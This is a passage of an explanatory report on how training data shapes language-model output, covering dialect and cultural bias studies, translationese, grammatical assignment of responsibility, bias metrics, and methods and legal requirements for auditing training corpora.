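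The researchers compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones to find the direction of the change. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unassisted Indian writing (*d* = 0.12). Both effects are small. The Indian participants also took more of their text from the suggestions (53 per cent, against 42 per cent for the Americans), which may explain part of the difference.

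The leave-request emails are more convincing evidence, because they contain no references to things like biryani or Diwali that would show where the writer is from. A program trained to tell Indian from American authors was right 82.9 per cent of the time on emails written without AI suggestions and 60 per cent on emails written with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55 per cent on the second group, so most of the detectable difference had disappeared. Better grammar does not seem to explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts for Indian and American authors.

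The festival essays show that cultural detail can disappear along with style. One Indian participant, writing unaided, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali. Another, writing with suggestions, described lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The second account is accurate but could describe festivals in many countries.

### English patterns in other languages

Translated text often keeps traces of the language it came from, which linguists call translationese. Models can produce it even when they aren't translating. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found translationese in every language tested, including English, but notably more in the others. A likely cause is the share of English in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) describes research in which models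 trained mostly on English seemed to use it internally as an intermediate language. It also describes an earlier finding that a multilingual model tended towards English-like grammar.

A model with English habits might use subject pronouns in Spanish more often than a Spanish speaker would. English needs the subject in "he did not pay", while Spanish normally omits the pronoun, as in "no pagó". The sentence "él no pagó" is also correct, but the added pronoun can suggest a contrast, as if someone else did pay.

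Grammatical gender creates a different problem, because the writer may have to supply a fact that the source leaves out. "The lawyer" does not indicate the lawyer's sex, but Spanish requires "el abogado" or "la abogada". If the masculine form is more common in the training text, a model may use it nearly every time, as with "defaulted" in the eviction example. Researchers would have to measure how often this happens in each language. A reader of the Spanish text cannot tell whether the masculine form is a default or information about the lawyer.

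### How models judge dialect

Models are worse at some kinds of English than at others. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well three models reproduced the dialect's grammar. One, a small Llama 3 model, used the habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly, only 14 per cent as often as human speakers did. Models also have more trouble understanding some non-standard English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that certain non-standard constructions made models answer test questions less well, and suggests a shortage of dialect in the training data could be the reason.

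Researchers have also tested whether language models associate dialects with negative traits in the people who use them. Sociolinguists study such associations in humans with the matched-guise test, in which listeners rate the character of speakers recorded in two dialects. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts this test for language models. The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They placed each version in a prompt about what a person who says this tends to be like, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". No prompt mentioned race. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, which gives less control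 but is more realistic, because people differ in what they write about as well as how they write.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English with traits more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in the comparison surveys, which began in 1933. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive.

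They then simulated two kinds of criminal judgment in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. For an unspecified crime, the models preferred conviction to acquittal 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants described as having committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. Because the models saw only a tweet, these rates do not predict what a model would do with a full case file. The rates also combine results from paired and unpaired tweets, so subject matter could explain some of the gap, although the two versions of the test gave broadly consistent results.

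Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. Developers filter out open racism and train models to avoid it, but the usual post-training examples do not teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, supports this account. The feedback made the open associations much more favourable but left the hidden ones roughly unchanged. A general bias against dialects or misspelt text did not explain the results.

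Newer models show the same kind of bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three later models rate the same paired tweets on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most differences were small to moderate. The gap for "articulate", one of the largest, had a *d* of 0.59 to 0.69. When the models saw both versions together, the differences generally grew, and for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, the average *d* rose by about 52 per cent. A court that asked a model to compare two witness statements would be using the side-by-side arrangement, which produced more bias.

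*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to seven German dialects and ten models. The dialect texts were Wikipedia articles, so they were neither casual nor about the writers' lives. In one task, a model had to recommend jobs such as psychiatrist and farmworker to two writers. About 95 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's choices followed the "uneducated" stereotype, a score of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The forced choice inflates such scores, because a slight preference applied every time produces the same score as a strong one. Still, in all 22 comparisons of these decisions that showed a significant difference, the larger model was more biased than the smaller one from the same family.

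In both studies, naming the dialect often made the bias worse, whereas the models Hofmann and colleagues tested were more positive when race was named. These results are compatible if developers have trained models to be careful about race but have paid little attention to dialect. Neither study repeated the simulated trials, so the conviction and sentencing figures still come only from GPT-4 and older models.

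### How grammar assigns responsibility

Suppose that a landlord changed the locks while the tenant was at work. A summary of facts could report this in several ways:

| Form | Sentence | Where the landlord appears |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The landlord changed the locks. | First, as the person acting |
| Passive with agent | The locks were changed by the landlord. | Last |
| Agentless passive | The locks were changed. | Nowhere |
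| Nominalisation | After a change of locks, the tenant left. | Nowhere, and only the tenant seems to act |

Every sentence is true, but the last two versions omit who changed the locks, which may decide the case if the law lets only a court officer carry out an eviction. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026), a study of how company executives talk to investors, also notes that the agentless passive leaves the responsible party unspecified.

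In model-written text, nominalisations may deserve more attention than the passives lawyers learn to watch for. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used agentless passives at about half the human rate and nominalisations at about twice the human rate. The evidence on passives is mixed, however. *"It is important to consult" a linguist*, a study of medical and financial advice, cites earlier work that found more passive voice in AI text than in human writing. Nominalisations can hide an actor as well as passives can. In research on AI in universities, *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) found 1,152 nominalisations concerning responsibility and 780 passives with no agent, by a rough automatic count. Its example "Verification is essential" sounds responsible but does not say who must verify what.

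*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) also offers a little evidence on how models respond to these forms. It asked models whether a bystander who saw a car break-in would go to the police. They predicted this in 80.6 per cent of answers when a passive sentence named the person responsible, 76.8 per cent when the sentence was active, and 75.8 per cent when a passive sentence did not name the person. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance in a few hundred answers, and those in a hiring scenario were even smaller.

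None of these studies measured how models assign responsibility when they summarise a case file, or whether they leave out who acted more often for one side than for the other. A summary that used the agentless passive throughout would be vague about both sides, but one that said "the tenant stopped paying" and then "the locks were changed" would identify only the tenant as having acted. Average rates of passive voice cannot show how often that happens.

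## How does training data shape meanings and assumptions?

A language model learns what a word means from the words around it in the training corpus, so whatever usually accompanies a word affects how the model uses it. If most texts about families describe a married couple with children, the model will tend to describe such a couple when a prompt says only "family". Similarly, the model can use a legal term in its everyday sense, or in the sense it has in another country's law.

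### Learning meaning from context

Linguists call this approach distributional semantics. Its central idea, which the British linguist J. R. Firth popularised in the 1950s, is that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Landlord" and "lessor" both appear near "rent", "lease" and "deposit", so a program can identify them as close in meaning from neighbouring words alone. "Tenant" has many of the same neighbours, so the program will also treat it as similar in meaning, although landlords and tenants are on opposite sides of most eviction cases.

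Earlier systems called word embeddings turned each word into a list of about 300 numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words' directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

Older word embeddings gave each spelling a single vector, so "will" the document and "will" the verb shared one. Current models adjust a word's representation to the surrounding text, so they represent "will" differently next to "executor" than next to "tomorrow". The associations a model learned in training therefore matter most where the prompt leaves something unspecified.

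### Measuring associations

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the best-known test for embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published the following year. They adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words and applied it to an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

The test takes two sets of target words, such as male names (*X*) and female names (*Y*), and two sets of attribute words, such as career words (*A*) and family words (*B*). The association of a single name *w* is

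*s*(*w*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*),

where the first mean runs over the career words *a* and the second over the family words *b*. The effect size is

*d* = [mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over all the names.

For careers and families, the effect size *d* was 1.81, with male names closer to the career words. This value can't be compared with effect sizes from human experiments, because the "subjects" here are words. The researchers also scored 50 occupations by how close they were to female words, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the United States. An association that is accurate for a workforce can still mislead a court about an individual.

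The test's word lists contain their own assumptions. "Family" is listed as pleasant, and "divorce", "poverty" and "jail" as unpleasant. Anyone who used those lists to check custody reports for bias would treat divorce as bad from the start.

For models that generate text, researchers can use probabilities instead of angles. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) took a step in this direction by comparing the probability of "he" in "he is a programmer" with its probability when the occupation was hidden. With a current model, a researcher can compare how likely the same continuation is after two contexts that differ in one detail. These probabilities are invented:

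| Next word | After "The tenant is married and will probably" | After "The tenant is divorced and will probably" | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "default" | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.92 |
| "pay" | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The first change is log(0.05/0.02) and the second is log(0.10/0.20), using natural logarithms. The difference between them is log 5, or about 1.61, so the odds of "default" against "pay" are five times as high for the divorced tenant. Using two continuations helps because any effect of the wording that makes both words more likely by the same factor cancels out.

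When a continuation has several tokens, *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) adds up their log-probabilities. Rare words are harder to score. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) abandons a score based on probability ratios because tiny, unreliable probabilities in the denominator produced enormous values.

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, deal with this by splitting the probability among a fixed list of words. In the example, "default" gets 9 per cent of the two words' combined probability for the married tenant and 33 per cent for the divorced one. They used these shares in place of the cosines in the 2016 formula, and found all ten of the original associations in GPT-2, the base model Mistral-7B and its post-trained version. The scores also correlated at 0.73 with the ratings the post-trained model gave when asked how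 pleasant 398 words were. That is decent evidence that the probabilities predict what a model writes, although most of those words had nothing to do with social groups. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide.

### What models fill in

In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for love stories about a nurse. The model usually wrote about a woman with a male partner. Same-sex couples became more common when the story's opening made the nurse a man. Even after the opening "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse a woman.

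A model can also introduce such defaults into a text it is only supposed to rewrite. In one example from *ProText* (2026), Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and a GPT model changed this to "her husband", which made Eli a woman. Such unplanned errors, including other mishandling of gender-neutral text, affected 2.2 per cent of the data. The rate is low, but in a court file each error would be an invented fact about a party.

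Models' assumptions about marriage are not always Western. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examined stories that models wrote in South Asian languages and reports that married characters were associated with words like "love" and "happy", while divorced and widowed women were associated with "lose" and "home".

Findings on "family" depend on the task. In stories about Black South African male characters, *Insidious by Design* (2026) found that the father had often died or disappeared before the story began. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors written for no particular country with those written for five named countries. For death, the metaphors with no country specified were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese or Indian ones, but for family they showed no significant lean. The two results are compatible because a metaphor for family life doesn't show who the model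 would place in the household.

"Reasonable" is harder to test, because the law deliberately leaves it open. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models, including how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the others gave an ideal one. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and corporations, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers call these last findings suggestive. The questions gave almost no context, whereas a judge deciding what was reasonable would have the facts of the case.

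A model's default idea of "property" can be a compromise that hardly anyone holds. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people recruited in China and 24 model configurations to divide 100 points of ownership between rival claimants in 42 disputes. On average, a model's answers resembled a person's about as closely as two people's answers resembled each other. But in a dispute over a shared tent, one group of people gave the buyer about half the points and another gave the buyer all of them, while the models gave the buyer 70. Models also generally divided ownership more evenly than people did. Because all the participants came from one country, the study cannot show whether models differ from people in general or whether the views in their training data differ from Chinese views.

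### Which country is the default?

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models' advice matches documented social norms. It used 9,261 everyday situations, built from published descriptions of norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, which by the Indonesian norm the host should put aside to open later. Three models from Meta, Google and Alibaba gave advice, and two other models judged whether it matched the documented norm.

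When the prompt named no country, the models' answers matched the norms of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand more often than those of the other countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The researchers also compared each model's internal state with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed that state least, which suggests that the models were already processing the situation as American.

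Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, reached a similar result using a different method. They identified internal features that respond to text about 22 countries and regions, then gave models creative writing prompts that mentioned none of these places. The features matched the United States best in 33.1 per cent of responses and the United Kingdom in 26.9 per cent. If the responses were spread evenly across all 22, these two countries would together account for about 9 per cent.

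A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict which country's values its answers reflect by default. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' answers to value questions and those of six countries. When the prompt mentioned no culture, DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, was closest to the United States and farthest from China. GPT-5 was also closest to the United States, but a model from the French company Mistral was slightly closer to Japan than to the United States. Asking for a particular culture didn't always bring a model's answers much closer to it. Prompting GPT-5 to reflect Japanese culture reduced its distance from Japan only from 255 to 253.

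Values also change over time. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests four recent models against surveys of 40 countries and distinguishes between placing a country correctly and tracking how its values change. A model could represent a country well in other respects but describe its attitudes to divorce as they were twenty years ago.

### Legal terms with other meanings

Training data can affect legal terms in the same way, because everyday writers and foreign lawyers use the same words. "Consideration" ordinarily means careful thought, but in English contract law it means what each side gives in return for the other's promise. Without it, a simple promise is usually unenforceable. A model will probably choose the legal sense when the question is clearly about contracts, but it may then apply the English rule too widely. Scots law does not require consideration, so an answer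 that a Scottish promise fails for lack of it would be wrong, even though it uses the term in its correct legal sense.

In law, "prejudice" has several meanings besides unfair bias. When an American court dismisses a claim "with prejudice", the claimant cannot bring it again. An English letter marked "without prejudice" is generally a settlement communication that the other side cannot show to the court. The French *préjudice* means harm or loss. If a model translates a tenant's *préjudice* as "the prejudice suffered by the tenant", an English reader may think the tenant is alleging discrimination.

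"Public order" suggests policing and riots to most English speakers. The French *ordre public* also covers rules that people cannot contract out of, including most of the protections in France's 1989 law on residential leases. English lawyers would usually speak of mandatory rules or public policy. Someone reading a summary that says a lease clause "threatens public order" might therefore not realize that the tenant's agreement to the clause has no effect.

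These examples show how the mix-up could happen, but researchers would have to test how often it does. The nearest evidence is *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which found that models' judgments about hidden fees in contracts were closer to ordinary consumers' than to elite lawyers'. Like consumers, the models rated the fees as more enforceable than fair. Judgments like these might interest a court looking for a term's ordinary meaning, but a client asking whether a fee is enforceable needs the legal answer.

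Putting the jurisdiction and its definition in the prompt should help. In the experiment by Arif and colleagues, giving only the country produced matching answers 58.2 to 74.5 per cent of the time. Adding the country's correct norm raised the share to between 92.6 and 95.5 per cent, while adding a false norm lowered it to between 16.2 and 42.9 per cent. If legal definitions work the same way, a retrieved page with the wrong jurisdiction's definition could override what the model had learned correctly.

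### Why the language of the question matters

A model predicts each word from all the text before it. Portuguese words appear mostly among other Portuguese words, in texts about Brazilian or Portuguese institutions. A question in Portuguese therefore makes continuations typical of those texts more likely, although the program doesn't switch to a separate Portuguese corpus. Models also carry English habits into other languages. And language is only a rough guide to jurisdiction, because a question in Spanish about a lease could come from Madrid or Mexico City.

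In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured how much the language matters for political topics. They tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, healthcare and public transport. For every combination of model, language and topic, they requested ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral, about 74,000 passages in all.

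For each combination, they then trained a simple classifier on the passages for and against, and used it to place the neutral passages between the two. The average placement is the "neutral point". This method compares the model only with its own arguments in the same language, so it does not impose an outside definition of the political centre. However, the neutral point can move when the arguments on either side change, even if the neutral text stays much the same.

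Most of the variation, 88 per cent, was between passages for the same model, language and topic, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. Language, alone or combined with topic, accounted for 62 per cent of the remainder, topic alone for 26 per cent, and everything involving the choice of model for 12 per cent. Comparing chatbots in the same language would therefore reveal little about the effect of language. A user who compared only one answer in each language would also learn little, because rewording the prompt can change an individual answer more than switching languages does.

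No language leaned the same way on every topic. On democracy, neutral passages in Arabic were closest to the case for democratic governance, and those in Japanese were closest to the case against. The gap between them was 1.67 units on the study's standardised scale. On public transport, Chinese passages were about 1.2 units closer to the supportive side than Portuguese ones. These patterns were largely consistent across models, and the average of ten models' results predicted the eleventh's with a mean correlation of 0.61.

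In a separate check, another model compared the help given to people requesting arguments for and against each position. It rated 14.5 per cent of 12,318 pairs of responses as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. The uneven pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. The rate depends on which model does the rating. A second model rated far fewer pairs as uneven, but they were concentrated on the same topics.

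### Is pretraining text the cause?

The language effect could come partly from translation. Amayuelas and colleagues built their prompts from short phrases translated by Claude Opus 4.7, and all 11 models received the same translations. If the Thai phrase for "with respect to" sounded slightly supportive, every model might shift in the same direction. An automated check flagged a possible reversal of meaning in 29 of the 225 translated words and phrases that set the prompt's stance, and Swahili had the most serious problems overall.

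The researchers estimated the effect of wording by swapping near-synonyms within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation could therefore explain a good part of the language effect, but it could explain all of it only if changing the translation moved the neutral point considerably more than swapping a synonym does.

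Post-training is harder to rule out because the study tested only post-trained models and the researchers had no access to their training data. Models from different companies could behave alike because they share web sources, but also because they use similar post-training methods or train on one another's outputs. The researchers also found no link between the neutral points and survey measures of values among speakers of each language, but with only 16 languages, they could easily have missed one.

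Other experiments show that pretraining alone can produce associations. Hodel and colleagues found all ten of the associations they studied in two base models, and the extra pretraining on Chinese news described earlier changed a model's answers about China. Neither experiment tested the shifts across 16 languages. Post-training can also change which associations affect an answer. When Arif and colleagues fine-tuned their models on correct answers to prompts containing false norms, the share of matching answers under a false norm rose to between 85 and 93 per cent, including for countries left out of the fine-tuning.

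A better test would use an open model with saved versions from before and after post-training, and two independently translated sets of prompts. If the language pattern were already present in the base model and appeared with both sets of prompts, pretraining text would be the most likely cause.

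## How can the training data itself be examined?

Anyone can examine a training corpus directly if its developer has published it, as the makers of Olmo 3 and Apertus did. A corpus audit can show what text the corpus contains, roughly how much, and which passages share wording with a model's answer. It is much harder to show that a particular document caused the answer. If a developer keeps its corpus private, outsiders depend on the short summaries that European and Californian law now requires.

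### Counting and searching

The simplest way to audit training data is to count its words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) provides counting and search tools for large open corpora, including C4 with its 365 million documents. Its search uses an inverted index, which lists the documents where each word appears, much as a book's index lists pages. To find documents about tenants who defaulted, the program takes the lists for "tenant" and "defaulted" and keeps the documents that appear on both.

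Infini-gram, another search tool, finds exact phrases with a suffix array. To build one, a program lists every position in the corpus and sorts the list alphabetically by the text that starts at each position. All the positions where the phrase "the tenant defaulted" starts are then next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, and the number of entries from the first to the last is how many times the phrase appears. Even with a trillion positions, finding each of the two takes only about 40 halvings.

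A count shows whether a phrase appears in the corpus and how often, but not what the writers meant by it. A search for "the tenant defaulted" also finds "the judge rejected the claim that the tenant defaulted", and it misses "she fell behind after losing her job". Even when a search finds nothing, the corpus may express the same idea in other words.

Counts can also differ from what the model was trained on. Developers cut text into pieces of fixed length, so two words in the same long document may never reach the model together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) searched the training batches of an OLMo model, about 2 trillion tokens, and found that pairs of terms occurred together about 6 per cent less often than in whole-document counts. Deliberate repetition, such as the sevenfold copying of some pages in Dolma 3, can cause a much larger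 discrepancy than this small error, so an auditor needs to know which version of the corpus the counts describe.

### Sampling and classifying

An auditor can find out what kinds of text a corpus contains by drawing documents at random and having people or a program label them. For instance, Ceron and colleagues used samples to count political documents. The method works well for common kinds of text but poorly for rare ones.

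Suppose one country's legal texts make up 0.01 per cent of the documents. A random sample of 200,000 documents will contain about 20 of them. From that count, an auditor can calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of about 0.006 to 0.015 per cent. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3's web collection, which has 9.7 billion documents, that is between about 0.6 million and 1.5 million legal texts.

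Twenty documents are plenty to prove that the country's law is present. If the true share is *s*, the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains none is about e^(−*ns*), which gives these figures for a sample of 200,000:

| True share of the corpus | Expected number in the sample | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 0.001% | 2 | 14% |
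| 0.0001% | 0.2 | 82% |

But 20 documents are too few to measure the balance of viewpoints. If 14 of them present evictions from the landlord's side, the estimate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 46 to 88. The corpus could be evenly divided or overwhelmingly on the landlords' side. Estimating the share to within 5 percentage points takes up to 385 legal texts, and finding that many would take a random sample of nearly 4 million documents.

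It takes less work to search for the country's legal texts and then sample from the results. The search terms then determine what the audit covers. A search limited to the websites of courts and parliaments would give a good sample of official law but leave out texts from groups such as tenants' associations.

The program that labels the documents makes errors, and in a rare category the wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones. For example, if a classifier found all 20 legal texts in a set of about 200,000 documents but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others, it would return about 220 documents, and only 9 per cent would be legal texts. Someone therefore has to read the flagged texts before reporting a number.

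Documents also vary widely in length. According to figures in *What's In My Big Data?*, the average document in the Pile, an older open corpus, has about 1,360 tokens, and the longest has 28 million. That document contains as much text as about 20,000 average ones, but it has the same chance as any other of being picked in a random sample of documents. An auditor who wants to know how much training a model received on a subject should therefore count tokens as well as documents.

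With enough computing power, researchers can scan a whole corpus instead of sampling it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) used a classifier to search 12 open corpora, more than 16 terabytes of compressed records, for African American Language. A complete scan removes sampling error, but the classifier can still mislabel text. The scan also left out parts of two corpora that had become unavailable because of copyright, so even an "open" corpus may no longer be available in full for an audit.

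### Tracing an answer to matching passages

A user may care less about the corpus as a whole than about one suspicious sentence. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, presented a tool that compares a model's answer with trillions of tokens of training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the main steps:

1. Split the answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each new word, use infini-gram to find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus.
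3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it does not break a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The tool then retrieves documents containing the remaining runs and ranks them by how closely their words match. In one example, an answer about the singer Celine Dion contains "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", which also occurs in the training data.

A match proves that the model's training text contained those words, but not that the matching page caused the answer. Dozens of other pages probably give Dion's birthplace, and the model might have written the same sentence without the one that the tool found. A long and unusual match is good evidence that the model memorised the text, while a match on a common phrase such as "the landlord must give notice" is very weak evidence. A match also doesn't prove that the sentence is true, since the page may be wrong.

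The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because small changes in wording hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. A model that replaces "tenant" with "lessee" throughout a paragraph would probably break the matches in the same way.

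### Estimating a document's influence

To test causation properly, a researcher would remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can afford to do this for every document in a large corpus. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which for a training document *d* and an answer *q* is

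influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*).

*L* is the prediction penalty that pretraining minimises. The gradient ∇*L* measures how that penalty would change if each of the model's internal settings moved slightly. *H* describes how the average penalty over the whole corpus curves as the settings change, and corrects for some settings moving more easily than others. A high score means that training on *d* pushed the settings in a direction that made *q* more likely, so removing *d* should make *q* less likely.

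The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the average penalty is lowest, which developers of neural networks rarely achieve. *H* is also far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. Estimating the effect of removing one document can also miss the effect of a group of documents. In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 sentences said that the tenant "defaulted". Removing one of them lowers the word's probability only from 80 per cent to 79.98, but removing all 800 lowers it to zero.

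Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the scores identify the right documents. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property, such as stating a fact. For cases where only the first model had learned the property, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest scores. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of these sentences had the relevant construction. For words like "himself" and "herself", the figure was only 30 per cent, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time.

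Facts were harder: at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and in a model trained on Wikipedia the maximum was 26 per cent. Most of the other sentences for that model mentioned only one half. They may still have helped, since a model is more likely to answer "Paris" if the word appears very often in its training data. But a lawyer who asked for the source of a statement would mostly get sentences that don't state it.

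Removing the supporting sentences also had less effect than one might expect. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with decent support in the corpus fell from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Some answers improved, because removing sentences about Warsaw also removed a wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

These models were tiny, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, in larger models, influential passages are more likely to state the fact. Even so, Sindlinger and colleagues mention tests on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters where the supporting documents reached the top 500 only 30 to 55 per cent of the time. They warn that influence scores could lead to unwarranted blame, and a court should not treat a high score as proof that a document caused an answer. Controlled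 training experiments, such as Waight and colleagues' with Chinese news, provide stronger evidence, but they usually concern a whole class of documents rather than a single one.

### What documentation should record

A corpus is much easier to audit if its builders documented how they made it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, named after the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses suit it, how to obtain it and who maintains it. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement gives the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language they use, who wrote or spoke them, who labelled them, and when, where and in what setting they were produced.

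A useful data statement for the Mombasa tenants' page would say more than "English web text". It would record that the page is in Kenyan English, that a tenants' organisation wrote it for people facing eviction, and its date. For legal texts, the statement should also give the jurisdiction, the issuing body, the period covered and whether the text is a translation. Nobody can write this for every page of a large corpus, so the documentation should give totals by language, place, period and type of source, along with the filters, weights and known gaps.

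Documentation may describe the data incorrectly, and readers can't check it without the corpus. It may also be missing altogether. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2 per cent of models had a model card, the equivalent document for models.

### What European law makes developers publish

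Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format for this summary. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

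The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, but not the documents that a system retrieves to answer a question. Developers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind. They must describe the data they bought, collected from users or generated with other models. For websites they crawled themselves, the template requires a list of the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of text, though small companies may list fewer.

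For someone worried about worldview bias, the main gap is that the Commission expressly does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. The Commission hopes the summaries will help other companies assess the diversity of the data, but it is difficult to see how they could without knowing how much of each kind of data there is.

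### What one summary tells a judge

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is seven pages long. A judge wondering whether to use the model for an eviction case could compare it with some practical questions:

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| How much text did the model train on? | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Does it include law? | Crawled sites include "legal and government resources", with no country or court named |
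| How recent is it? | OpenAI collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, with no dates by subject |
| Which languages does it cover? | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of official EU languages, with no figures |
| Which websites does it include? | Types of site only, and Common Crawl without saying which crawls |
| Did other models write any of it? | Yes, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, with no amounts |

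The judge learns from the summary that the corpus contains some legal material, that part of it is recent, and that earlier models wrote part of it, so the new model may reproduce their patterns. But the judge cannot tell whether the corpus includes the country's current housing law, how much commentary came from landlords' lawyers, or what the quality filters removed. Even if that country's law made up 0.01 per cent of the text, which would be at least a billion tokens, the summary would read the same without it.

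Naming the crawls would have let anyone check whether a particular court's website was in them. OpenAI gives the period of its own crawling as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in 2015. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's Californian disclosure puts the start of data collection at around 2018. The 2013 date may refer to the age of some pages, but the European summary does not explain it.

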